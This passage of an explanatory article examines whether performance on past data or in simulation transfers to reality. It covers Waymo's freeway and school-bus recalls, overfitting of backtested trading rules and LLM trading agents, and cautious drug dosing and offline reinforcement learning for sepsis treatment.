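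On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways. The other followed a collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already updated the software for that fault.

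None of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. But by the formula at the start of this section, that record is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 24% that the next such incident causes a collision. The near misses gave Waymo and California a reason to act before a worker died. They were less useful for correcting the cars, which repeated the same kind of mistake after Waymo had tried to fix it.

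These failures don't contradict the crash statistics. A fleet can be much safer than people on average and still be unreliable in situations most people handle easily. Illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, and Waymo's comparison excludes the incidents on freeways.

### Koopman's criticisms and Waymo's replies

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless-car safety, has long argued that average crash rates are not enough. He says the cars have driven too few miles so far to support firm conclusions about deaths, and Waymo agrees.

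Koopman also argues that a good average does not excuse reckless behaviour. If a human driver regularly passed stopped school buses, a court would not acquit them for having fewer crashes than their neighbours. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using a set of internal tests and a structured argument that it calls a safety case, and does not claim that its crash statistics settle the question. It responds to those who would delay driverless cars until they are perfect by citing a RAND study, which found that releasing slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Neither reply resolves Koopman's objection, because Waymo had judged the cars ready before they drove into the construction zones.

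The software also changes, so miles driven by last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's, and a new version can introduce new faults. Waymo answers that researchers commonly pool different versions when they study safety technology, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a clear result. Most of its miles are also recent, because the fleet has grown quickly.

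Koopman's deepest objection concerns the *heavy tail*, the very large number of events that are each extremely rare. Suppose a fleet meets a surprise once every 10,000 miles. If there are 10,000 equally likely kinds of surprise, each occurs once in 100 million miles. After 271.3 million miles, the fleet will have met about 93% of the kinds, and a new kind will turn up only once every 150,000 miles. But if there are a million kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, the fleet will have met fewer than 3% of them. Nearly every surprise will still be new, however carefully the developers correct each fault they find.

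Waymo replies that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet situations that an individual driver rarely sees. It argues that its crash rate could not be so low unless the cars handled many of these situations. The crash rate is good evidence that they can handle pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. It is weaker evidence that they can handle the rarest events, where they would have to generalise from one kind of surprise to another. The construction zones are discouraging here because the cars failed again at a kind of event they had already met.

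### What would settle the question

If Waymo's cars have one-fifth of the human death rate, the company will probably be able to show it within about 580 million miles, which would take roughly two more years at the pace of early 2026. Regulators could draw the same conclusions about other companies if they required all of them to report their driverless miles as well as their crashes. IIHS wants a better reporting system for this purpose, because researchers cannot keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow.

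A low death rate would still not show whether cars can learn about a danger before they encounter it. To test this, developers could train the cars, in simulation only, on a kind of event the fleet has never encountered, and then stage it on a closed track with dummies in place of people. They could also publish how often they expect a new version to make a particular mistake, and compare that prediction with what happens on the road. A simulator that repeatedly made accurate predictions about new situations would deserve trust in situations too dangerous to stage.

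Waymo ran an informal version of this test in July 2026, when it judged its cars ready to return to the freeways. By November, they had been involved in eleven closed-lane incidents. The next return would be more informative if Waymo predicted the number of incidents per million miles beforehand and gave California or another outside body the data to check the prediction.

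## Trading: does success on past data carry over to live markets?

Trading rules that made money on past data usually make less afterwards, and many make nothing. Exchanges have recorded prices for decades, including during real market crashes, and a program can replay them any number of times without losing money. But even decades of prices are a short record, so a long enough search will find rules that made money on it only by luck. Live markets also react to the people who trade in them, which recorded prices can't do.

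### What a backtest measures

A backtest applies a trading rule to past prices and computes the profits and losses it would have made. One popular rule is to own a share whenever its average price over the past m days is higher than its average over the past n days, where m is smaller than n. A trader can test hundreds of pairs of m and n and keep the most profitable.

To compare results, traders often use the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides a rule's average return by how much its returns vary:

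SR = (μ / σ) × √q

Here μ is the average return per period in excess of a safe investment such as government debt, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and q is the number of periods in a year. A rule that beats government debt by 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

A worthless rule has a true ratio of 0, but luck makes its measured ratio after y years vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. For five years that is 0.45, so a single worthless rule has only a 1.3% chance of a measured ratio of 1 or more.

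### The best of 45 worthless rules

The odds change if the trader tests many rules and keeps the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of N independent, worthless rules will look. Measured in standard deviations, its expected result is about

(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 45 rules this gives 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or 2.24 standard deviations. With five years of data, one standard deviation is 1/√5, so the best rule has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.24/√5, which is 1. Its expected ratio in the future is still 0.

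Trying seven variants is enough to produce the same result on two years of data, and trying a thousand is enough on more than ten years. This is *overfitting*, in which a rule fits chance features of one dataset instead of a pattern that will recur. A system trained in a faulty simulator exploits the simulator's errors in much the same way.

Bailey and colleagues also generated about four years of daily prices at random and looked for the best day of the month to trade. They tried 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. The test was wrong because it did not account for the other 8,799 combinations.

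Choosing the trading rule that did best on past data can even make later losses likely. Profits sometimes reverse, for example when many investors crowd into a trade and then leave it. When Bailey and colleagues simulated profits that tended to return to a long-run level, the rules that did best in the first half of the record did worst in the second.

A common safeguard against overfitting is to hold back some data and test the chosen rule on it. This works only once, because a trader who tries 45 rules on the held-back data and keeps the best has overfitted to that data as well.

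### Two corrections for the number of trials

One correction estimates the *probability of backtest overfitting* by splitting the record repeatedly:

1. The researcher records the returns of every variant, including the discarded ones.
2. They cut the record into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
3. They use half the blocks to choose a winner and the other half to test it. Sixteen blocks allow 12,870 such splits.
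4. For each split, they note how the winner ranks among all the variants on the test half.
5. The estimate is the share of splits in which the winner ranks in the bottom half.

If all the variants are worthless, the winner's later rank is a matter of luck, and the estimate averages about 50%. If one variant is much better than the rest, it keeps winning, and the estimate is close to zero.

The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which Bailey and López de Prado published in 2014, instead raises the standard that a rule must meet. *How hard is it to pick the right model?* lists it among the ways to adjust for the number of trials. Suppose a rule has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. If it was the only rule tried, its ratio is 3.4 standard deviations above zero, which gives more than 99.9% confidence that the rule has some value. If it was the best of 45, the researcher compares its ratio with 1,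 which is what the best of 45 worthless rules would be expected to reach by luck. The rule's ratio is only 1.1 standard deviations above 1, so confidence falls to 87%.

The method also accounts for lopsided returns. A firm that sells options, as LJM did, can collect steady income for years before one enormous loss, and its Sharpe ratio looks excellent until then.

Neither correction works if researchers hide their failed attempts. Bailey and colleagues compare this to a fraud in which someone emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the sender drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the split with the rest. After ten months, ten people will have received ten correct forecasts in a row.

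### How rules performed afterwards

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues at Quantopian (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 trading programs that users had written on the company's website. Each program had at least six months of results on data that its author had not used to design it. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in these later results. The more backtests an author had run, the more the later results fell short of the backtested ones.

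The first finding sounds worse than it is, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. Luck alone gives six-month Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of 1.4. If the programs' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. But this noise does not explain why the heavily tested programs fell further short of their past results, as we would expect from overfitting.

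The winner of Quantopian's first contest said he searched the web for lists of the test period's best-performing stocks and had his program buy them. The program did very well during the one-month contest and then collapsed. Two of the researchers replied that backtests are still useful for finding programming errors and ruling out hopeless ideas. Professionals have the same trouble. Alpha Architect (2018), an investment firm, summarises a study of 215 strategies sold by investment banks, whose performance fell by a median of 73% once they went live.

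Published academic findings have held up better. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, re-examined 97 company characteristics that researchers had used to predict share returns. For each, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst. The average return was 0.58% a month in the period of the original study. Compared with that period, it was 26% lower between the end of the study period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

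The 26% is an upper limit on the effect of overfitting and similar biases, because some investors probably heard about the results before publication. The original studies covered 27 years on average, so luck could affect their results less than it could affect the short records of most trading programs.

### Imitators, costs and the trader's own effect

Most of the remaining decline probably came from investors who read the research and traded on it. McLean and Pontiff found that trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and that returns fell further for shares that were easy to trade. A trader who buys an underpriced share raises its price, and imitators raise it further, whereas a driverless car that learns to brake for pedestrians doesn't make braking less effective.

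Recorded prices do not include the trader's own orders. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, estimates their effect as

daily volatility × √(order size / average daily trading volume)

If a share typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of its daily volume costs an extra 0.2%, and an order for a quarter of the volume costs an extra 1% by the same formula. A trading rule that is profitable with a small account may therefore lose money with a large one.

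Ordinary trading costs can also erase a strategy's profit. In Wang's data, a language model's rating of each day's headlines slightly predicted the next day's returns. But following the ratings meant replacing 82% of the top-ranked shares every day, and a cost of 0.027% per trade would have wiped out the profit.

Markets also change, so a trader who tests a rule on only one year of data can expect far too much from it. In Wang's tests, a simple rule that followed price trends gained 67.4% in 2020, lost 5.9% in 2022 and gained 19.0% in 2026 up to 11 November. Buying after positive headlines gained 23.4% in 2020 and lost 16.3% in 2022.

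### When the test reveals the future

A backtest must use only information that a trader could have had at the time. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, and the backtest had traded on them at that day's closing price. When he delayed trading until the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

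Such leaks are easy to miss. Wang planted several kinds in his own software, and an automated check found none of the one-day leaks in the 2026 data because it examined days on which the program made no decisions. After he moved the check to decision days, it found all 48 planted leaks.

A further problem with language models is that their training data may cover the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the impressive backtested returns of most language-model traders disappear once the test goes beyond the period the model knows about. Wang found less damage from memory, since showing GPT-5.6 Luna the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts,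 even though it remembered the period. How much memory distorts a backtest therefore depends on the model and the task.

With these precautions, Wang ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times on American shares in 2020, 2022 and 2026. He subtracted the returns explained by each run's exposure to the market and to broad types of share. After this adjustment, no run had a statistically significant profit, and the average was a loss of 2.3% a year. He also ran two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without headlines and with headlines swapped between companies, and neither change measurably affected their returns. Even a 10% annual advantage could have gone undetected in a single run, but the average over all 91 runs makes a large advantage unlikely for these six models, though more capable models might do better.

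### Live tests in 2025 and 2026

Testing on live markets prevents models from using information from the future. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gave language models streaming prices and news, and found that high scores on ordinary tests did not carry over to trading. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that the software around a model affected results more than the choice of model. But live tests are short. *LiveTradeBench* covered 50 trading days, and over that period a trader with no skill has about a one-in-three chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1.

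*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports one favourable result. Its practice account, which used no real money, gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the American market gained 14.4%. The account also had a larger temporary loss than the fund. It ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models the system was designed for, so its results provide little evidence about whether those models can trade.

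In the largest test with real money, most agents lost money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe 3,505 language-model agents that their company ran for users over 21 days. The agents traded twelve memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with no business behind them. They paid a 2.3% fee on both purchases and sales, so a coin had to rise by 4.8% before an agent broke even. The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16.2% made a profit.

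The agents also tended to act alike. On one day, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour. A backtest of one agent would not show what happens when hundreds of copies place the same order.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper on the same agents, calls its findings on profitability observational. For example, owners who gave precise numerical instructions profited more often, but they may have been more careful in other ways.

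Barton and colleagues' second group of agents traded mostly simulated money at live prices, in contracts that pay out according to the price of a cryptocurrency or other asset. Over four days in August 2026, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human traders with small accounts on the same exchange. The agents lost money overall, even though the simulation left out some of the costs of real trading.

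### How much to stake

A trader with a real advantage can still be ruined by betting too much. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a player bets a share of their wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads wins 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%, so the average gain is 5% of the stake per toss.

Suppose that the player stakes everything. One head and one tail multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. In general, typical growth per round is

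√[(1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.4α)] − 1

| Share staked | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 149 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 186 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | 0.5 |

Players who stake everything average about 13,000 after 100 rounds, but nearly all of that comes from a few enormous winners. As with the delivery robot, the average doesn't show what happens to most players. A standard reinforcement learning program also learned to stake too much and lost money, while programs trained to maximise long-run growth learned to win.

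For a bet with equal chances of gaining a share g of the stake and losing a share l, the stake that grows fastest is

α = (g − l) / (2gl)

which is 25% here. Investors call this the Kelly criterion. It requires the true odds, and an overfitted backtest makes the odds look too good. If a backtest suggests that heads wins 80% instead of 50%, the formula recommends staking 62.5%, and the player's wealth then typically shrinks by 0.8% a round. Overfitting can therefore turn a good bet into a losing one.

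Borrowing speeds up ruin. If a position is worth five times the trader's own stake, a 20% price fall wipes out the stake. Barton and colleagues found that their second group of agents typically borrowed this much whether prices were calm or volatile. Only 3.2% of positions were forcibly closed because the stake was nearly gone, but these accounted for 74% of all losses, before subtracting gains. The simulation forced closures later than the real exchange would have, so real trading might have led to more of them. Requiring agents to state how far they were from forced closure didn't make them more careful. Barton and colleagues concluded that the software that places the orders has to enforce limits.

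### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software installation rather than a bad forecast. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new order-handling software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that still switched on an old trading function on the eighth server. That function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading. It made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

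Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback made the damage worse because the old version contained the fault, so those servers then had the same fault too. Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million, and it merged with a rival the following year.

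No backtest of Knight's trading rules would have revealed that an installation was missing. A trial with a few small orders might have, and a firm-wide limit on what the software could buy or sell would have kept the loss small. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate limits of this kind.

### What small live stakes can reveal

Traders can stage a release by first trading with a little real money. Within days, this can reveal software faults, delays and fees that the simulation left out. The trader can later run the backtest over the same days and compare its trades with the real ones. If they differ, the simulator is wrong, whether or not the trader made a profit.

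Finding out whether a rule has any real advantage takes much longer. A rule with a true Sharpe ratio of s typically needs 4/s² years before its record is two standard deviations above zero, which is four years for a ratio of 1 and 16 years for a ratio of 0.5. Larger stakes don't shorten this, and neither do extra accounts following the same rule, because they are all exposed to the same market movements. By then, imitators may have removed the advantage.

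Small orders hardly move prices, so they don't show what large ones would cost. A trader can learn this by increasing the order size in steps and comparing the cost at each step with the predicted cost. Rare disasters are harder to detect in a trial, because a strategy that collapses once in ten years on average has about a 90% chance of getting through one year unharmed. The trader therefore has to decide in advance how large a loss they could survive and set the full stake accordingly.

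## Medicine: can cautious dosing and patient records replace free experiment?

Doctors cannot try treatments on people as freely as AlphaZero tried moves, so medical researchers use two substitutes. With a new drug, they start at a very small dose and raise it in steps. With treatments already in use, they can study past patients' records, and some now train reinforcement learning programs on them. Cautious dosing usually protects people, but it failed badly in 2006 and 2016, when new drugs affected volunteers in ways researchers had not expected from animal tests. Programs trained on patient records have produced plausible treatment rules, but very few researchers have tested these rules on patients.

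### Raising the dose in steps

Researchers usually use the first trial of a cancer drug to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. They decide beforehand which side effects are unacceptable, then look for the dose that causes them in a chosen share of patients, usually around 20–33%, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. They accept such a high rate because the patients are seriously ill and a stronger dose may work better. The first group takes a dose that animal tests suggest is safe, and researchers then extend the range of doses they consider safe upwards, assuming that harm increases with the dose.

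Most trials use the "3+3" rule, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a course held in Brussels in 1972:

1. Three patients take the current dose, starting at least seven days apart.
2. If none of them has an unacceptable side effect, the next three patients take the next higher dose.
3. If one of them does, three more patients take the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of these three has such a side effect.
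4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the trial stops and the researchers choose the dose below.

If a dose harms a share p of patients, the chance that the trial moves past it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the three patients is harmed. The second is the chance that exactly one of them is harmed and none of the next three is.

| Share of patients the dose harms | Chance that the trial moves past it |
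|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 3% |

A dose that harms half of patients therefore has about a one-in-six chance of passing. If it passes, the next group takes a higher dose. Rare harms are much harder to catch. A dose that kills one patient in 100 has a 94% chance of killing none of six patients.

### Using all the results so far

The 3+3 rule uses only the results from patients at the current dose. The *continual reassessment method* combines the results from every dose in a mathematical model of how risk rises with the dose. After each group, researchers update the model's estimates and give the next group the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

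Suppose that the target is 25% and that, at the start, researchers consider it equally likely that the drug is mild, moderate or harsh:

| | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the drug is mild | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Risk if it is moderate | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Risk if it is harsh | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Estimate after no harm in three patients at the low dose | 11% | 23% | 41% |
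| Estimate after harm in two of the next three, at the medium dose | 17% | 34% | 54% |

After the first group, the medium dose has the estimated risk of harm closest to 25%, so the second group takes it. Two of those patients suffer harm, and the low dose is now closest. The 3+3 rule would end the trial here. Under the continual reassessment method, doctors can treat more patients at the low dose and raise the dose again if enough of them do well.

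The method depends on its starting assumptions. In this example, the estimated risk of the medium dose before any results is about 27%, so a trial that followed the method literally would give that dose to its first patients. Researchers therefore add safeguards. *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, a trial protocol, adds an initial group of three patients and forbids skipping untried doses. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* describes a variant that limits the probability of exceeding the tolerable dose. In this example, a 25% limit would allow the medium dose after the first group, when there is a 21% chance that the drug is harsh, but not after the second, when the chance is 53%.

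*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* found that 74% of cancer dose-finding trials from 2020 to 2022 still used the simpler 3+3 rule, down from 88% in an earlier review.

### TGN1412 and the monkeys

First trials of drugs for other diseases often use healthy volunteers, who rarely suffer serious harm. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that its developers hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activated immune cells called T cells through CD28, a molecule on their surface. Within minutes the men began to react as their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, signalling molecules that drive inflammation. All six needed intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. They survived, but some had permanent injuries.

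Macaques had received the drug without apparent harm, and *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* offers an explanation. The human cells that reacted were mainly a type of memory T cell, and in macaques these cells lose CD28 as they mature. Laboratory rodents live in such clean conditions that they don't develop these cells. The researchers had set the starting dose as a fraction of the dose they predicted would be harmless, but they based that prediction on animals that lacked the dangerous reaction.

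However, *TGN1412*, a review of the case, notes that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have made the researchers more careful. It also criticises the researchers for doing too few tests on human cells.

The six men received the drug at about the same time. The reaction began within minutes, so waiting a few hours after the first injection would probably have spared five of them, even though the animal evidence was misleading.

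### BIA 10-2474 and repeated doses

BIA 10-2474 was a drug for pain and anxiety that blocked an enzyme called FAAH. In trials in Rennes, France, volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg, and no safety concerns arose. In January 2016, another group took 50 mg a day. After five or six days, several developed severe neurological symptoms, and one fell into a coma and died.

The trial had shown that one large dose was safe, but not that several smaller doses in a row were. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* suggests that the drug may have had a threshold above which harm appeared abruptly. SafeOpt also has difficulty with abrupt changes.

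The animal evidence was also ambiguous. *Beyond Body Weight* says that animals tolerated BIA 10-2474 adequately, but *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that several animals died as researchers raised the dose to find the highest tolerable one, and that some became weak and unsteady even at lower doses. Similar drugs were also a poor guide to its risks. According to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without such effects, and regulators concluded that BIA 10-2474 caused harm by acting on something other than FAAH.

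The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first trials in humans after the TGN1412 disaster and revised it after the death in Rennes. The revision came into force on 1 February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. It recommends staggered dosing, in which one volunteer takes the drug before the rest of the group. A one-day gap would have been more than enough in the TGN1412 trial, but in Rennes the first volunteer would have had to start nearly a week before the others.

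### Learning from patient records

Once a drug is in use, hospitals record what doctors gave, when they gave it and what happened next. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on these records without trying it on patients. Unlike imitation learning, it also uses the outcomes, so it can in principle find a better policy than the one the doctors followed.

Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which an infection triggers a reaction that damages the patient's own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but often disagree about the doses. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients to show what can go wrong. Their program chose one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses every four hours.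 It received a reward at the end if the patient lived and a penalty if the patient died.

The program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records included almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so the data contained no evidence against the program's prediction that such patients would do better.

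Designers therefore make such programs pessimistic about treatments that doctors seldom tried. A simple way is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows:

score = average outcome − c / √n

Suppose 60% of 400 patients survived after treatment A, and all four patients who received treatment B survived. If c is 1, A scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and B scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the program recommends A. If B is better, that recommendation is wrong, and the program cannot collect more data to correct it.

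Pessimism doesn't correct for *confounding*, in which something affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so high doses can look harmful even if they help. Researchers can adjust for differences in illness that the hospital recorded, but no statistical test can establish that it recorded everything that mattered.

### Scoring a new policy on old patients

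Researchers also need to estimate how well a new policy would work before anyone uses it. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The usual method gives each patient's record a weight, much as driving testers do when they exaggerate danger in a simulator:

w = the product, over all decisions, of π(a | s) / b(a | s)

Here a is the treatment the doctor chose in state s, b is the doctors' policy and π is the new policy. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × R, where R is the patient's total reward. If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, w is zero for any record in which the doctor ever chose a different one, and that record adds nothing to the sum.

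Suppose the doctors' choices match the new policy half the time. The chance that all ten decisions for a patient match is then (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In a dataset of 17,000 patients, about 17 records would match on every decision, and one more death among those 17 would raise the estimated death rate by about six percentage points.

Gottesman and colleagues had this problem with real data. Only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had been treated throughout as the new policy recommended. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

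Such small and unusual groups can make a terrible policy look good. In one version of the calculation, the policy that scored best was never to treat anyone. The only patients who matched it had received neither fluids nor vasopressors because they were less ill to begin with.

Other ways of scoring the policy had different faults. A model learned from the records predicted a value of about 70 for the new policy, even though saving every patient, with stays of average length, would have given only about 50. Another popular method plots the death rate against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. The death rate was lowest where the doses agreed, which seemed to favour the new policy, but the graphs looked much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone.

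Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only treatments that doctors have often used and policies close to current practice. This makes the estimates more reliable, but it rules out most discoveries that could come from free experiment.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They grouped patients' conditions into a limited number of states, used records to estimate how each treatment moved patients between states, and computed the best policy in the resulting model. Senior researcher Aldo Faisal said the program had learned from nearly 100,000 patients, while an intensive-care doctor sees roughly 15,000 in a career (Imperial BRC, 2018). When doctors did not follow its advice, they had on average given too much fluid and too little vasopressor.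 Digital Health reported the claim that its decisions were as good as or better than the doctors' 98% of the time.

That figure was an estimate from old records, subject to all the difficulties that Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and Faisal, had described in a paper five months earlier. In one experiment particularly relevant to the AI Clinician, they sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a treatment policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices, although the data and the method were the same.

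Programs can also get the order of events wrong, a more basic error that went unnoticed for years. They usually divide records into equal blocks of time and summarise the patient's condition over each block. But a doctor may have given a drug early in the block, before many of the measurements in the summary. The program then treats the later measurements as the reason for the earlier decision. Shengpu Tang and colleagues found this error in 80% of the sepsis papers they examined, including their own earlier work, according to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026). A policy trained on such data still scores well if the test data contain the same error. In simulations, corrected policies reduced deaths by 8–10%, while the faulty ones did not reduce them.

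Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a "passive evaluation" of the AI Clinician in British hospitals, in which the program runs without directing treatment. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study* describes a later pilot that asked doctors whether they agreed with the program's suggested doses and whether they would step in if a machine gave those doses automatically. Such studies can reveal software faults and absurd recommendations, but they can't show whether the program's advice helps patients.

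### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS project). In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but guidelines offer little advice on when to add it. The program only had to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. It learned from 3,608 patients in California, and the researchers then tested its rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

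The program would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would have started vasopressin at a lower median dose of norepinephrine, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose care matched the program's rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 27%. Their odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, were 53% lower.

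Kalimouttou and colleagues tested this result more carefully than most. They calculated that an unrecorded variable could explain it away if it changed both the chance of receiving the recommended care and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46. That is not a large effect in intensive care, and the records omitted the source of the infection and how soon doctors had dealt with it. The link with mortality also lost statistical significance when the program made decisions every two hours, or when each part of the reward was weighted equally. The researchers concluded that doctors should not rely on the rule without randomised trials.

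Other studies of patient records had conflicting results. ICU Management & Practice (2025) reported one in which patients who started vasopressin within six hours had 31% lower odds of death. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses another, which attributed outcomes more to how ill patients were when they received the drug than to the timing.

In October 2026, Ithan Peltan and colleagues published VASSPR, a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin in 3,959 patients at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The hospitals added vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached either 0.1 (early) or 0.4 (late) micrograms per kilogram per minute. According to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026), 31.8% of patients died within 28 days under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one, a difference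 that was not significant. The median number of days without kidney replacement therapy was 29 under both.

VASSPR compared a similar difference in timing, since patients started vasopressin at median doses of 0.14 and 0.34, but it did not test the OVISS rule, which uses many more measurements. It did not show the large kidney benefit that OVISS found in the records. A modest effect on deaths remains possible, because chance alone could shift the difference by about three percentage points either way if the two groups were about equal in size. The strategies also changed treatment for only some patients. Even among those whose care was most likely to differ, 68% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 43% under the late one.

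### Few tests on patients

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Only three tested a policy in a prospective trial, which follows patients after it begins. Two others used a simulated environment, and 45 relied entirely on old records. One of the three trials concerned insulin for diabetes, which suits this approach because doctors can tell from blood sugar within hours whether a dose was right.

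The pattern continued with VentPilot, a program that recommends ventilator settings, which appeared in October 2026. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations spent 3.1 more days alive and off the ventilator at one hospital and 5.0 more at another. But as Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out, nobody had assigned patients to be treated according to its advice.

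Medical software can pass a randomised trial. PETRUSHKA, a program that helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant, was tested in one with more than 500 adults in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. Patients who used it were about 40% less likely to stop their medication in the first eight weeks, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026). PETRUSHKA predicts which drug will suit a patient, and doctors can change the drug later. That made the trial much easier to run safely than one of a program that adjusts treatment every hour.

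### What a randomised trial would settle

If a trial randomly assigns patients to receive a policy's recommendations or not, the two groups will differ only by luck in how ill they are, including in ways that no hospital records. A large difference in deaths must then come from the policy. The trial also measures what happens when doctors can overrule the program, and it includes every patient in the comparison, not just the few whose past treatment matched the policy's recommendations.

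Such a trial needs about 7,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 30%, and more if researchers randomise whole hospitals. Even then, it could miss a fault that kills one patient in 10,000. A program that keeps learning after the trial would need new tests.

A randomised trial is still an experiment on people, but researchers can restrict it to treatments that doctors already consider acceptable. Both VASSPR strategies were already in common use. If a program recommended something doctors never do, researchers would have to introduce it like a new drug, with a few patients at a time and a rule for when to stop.

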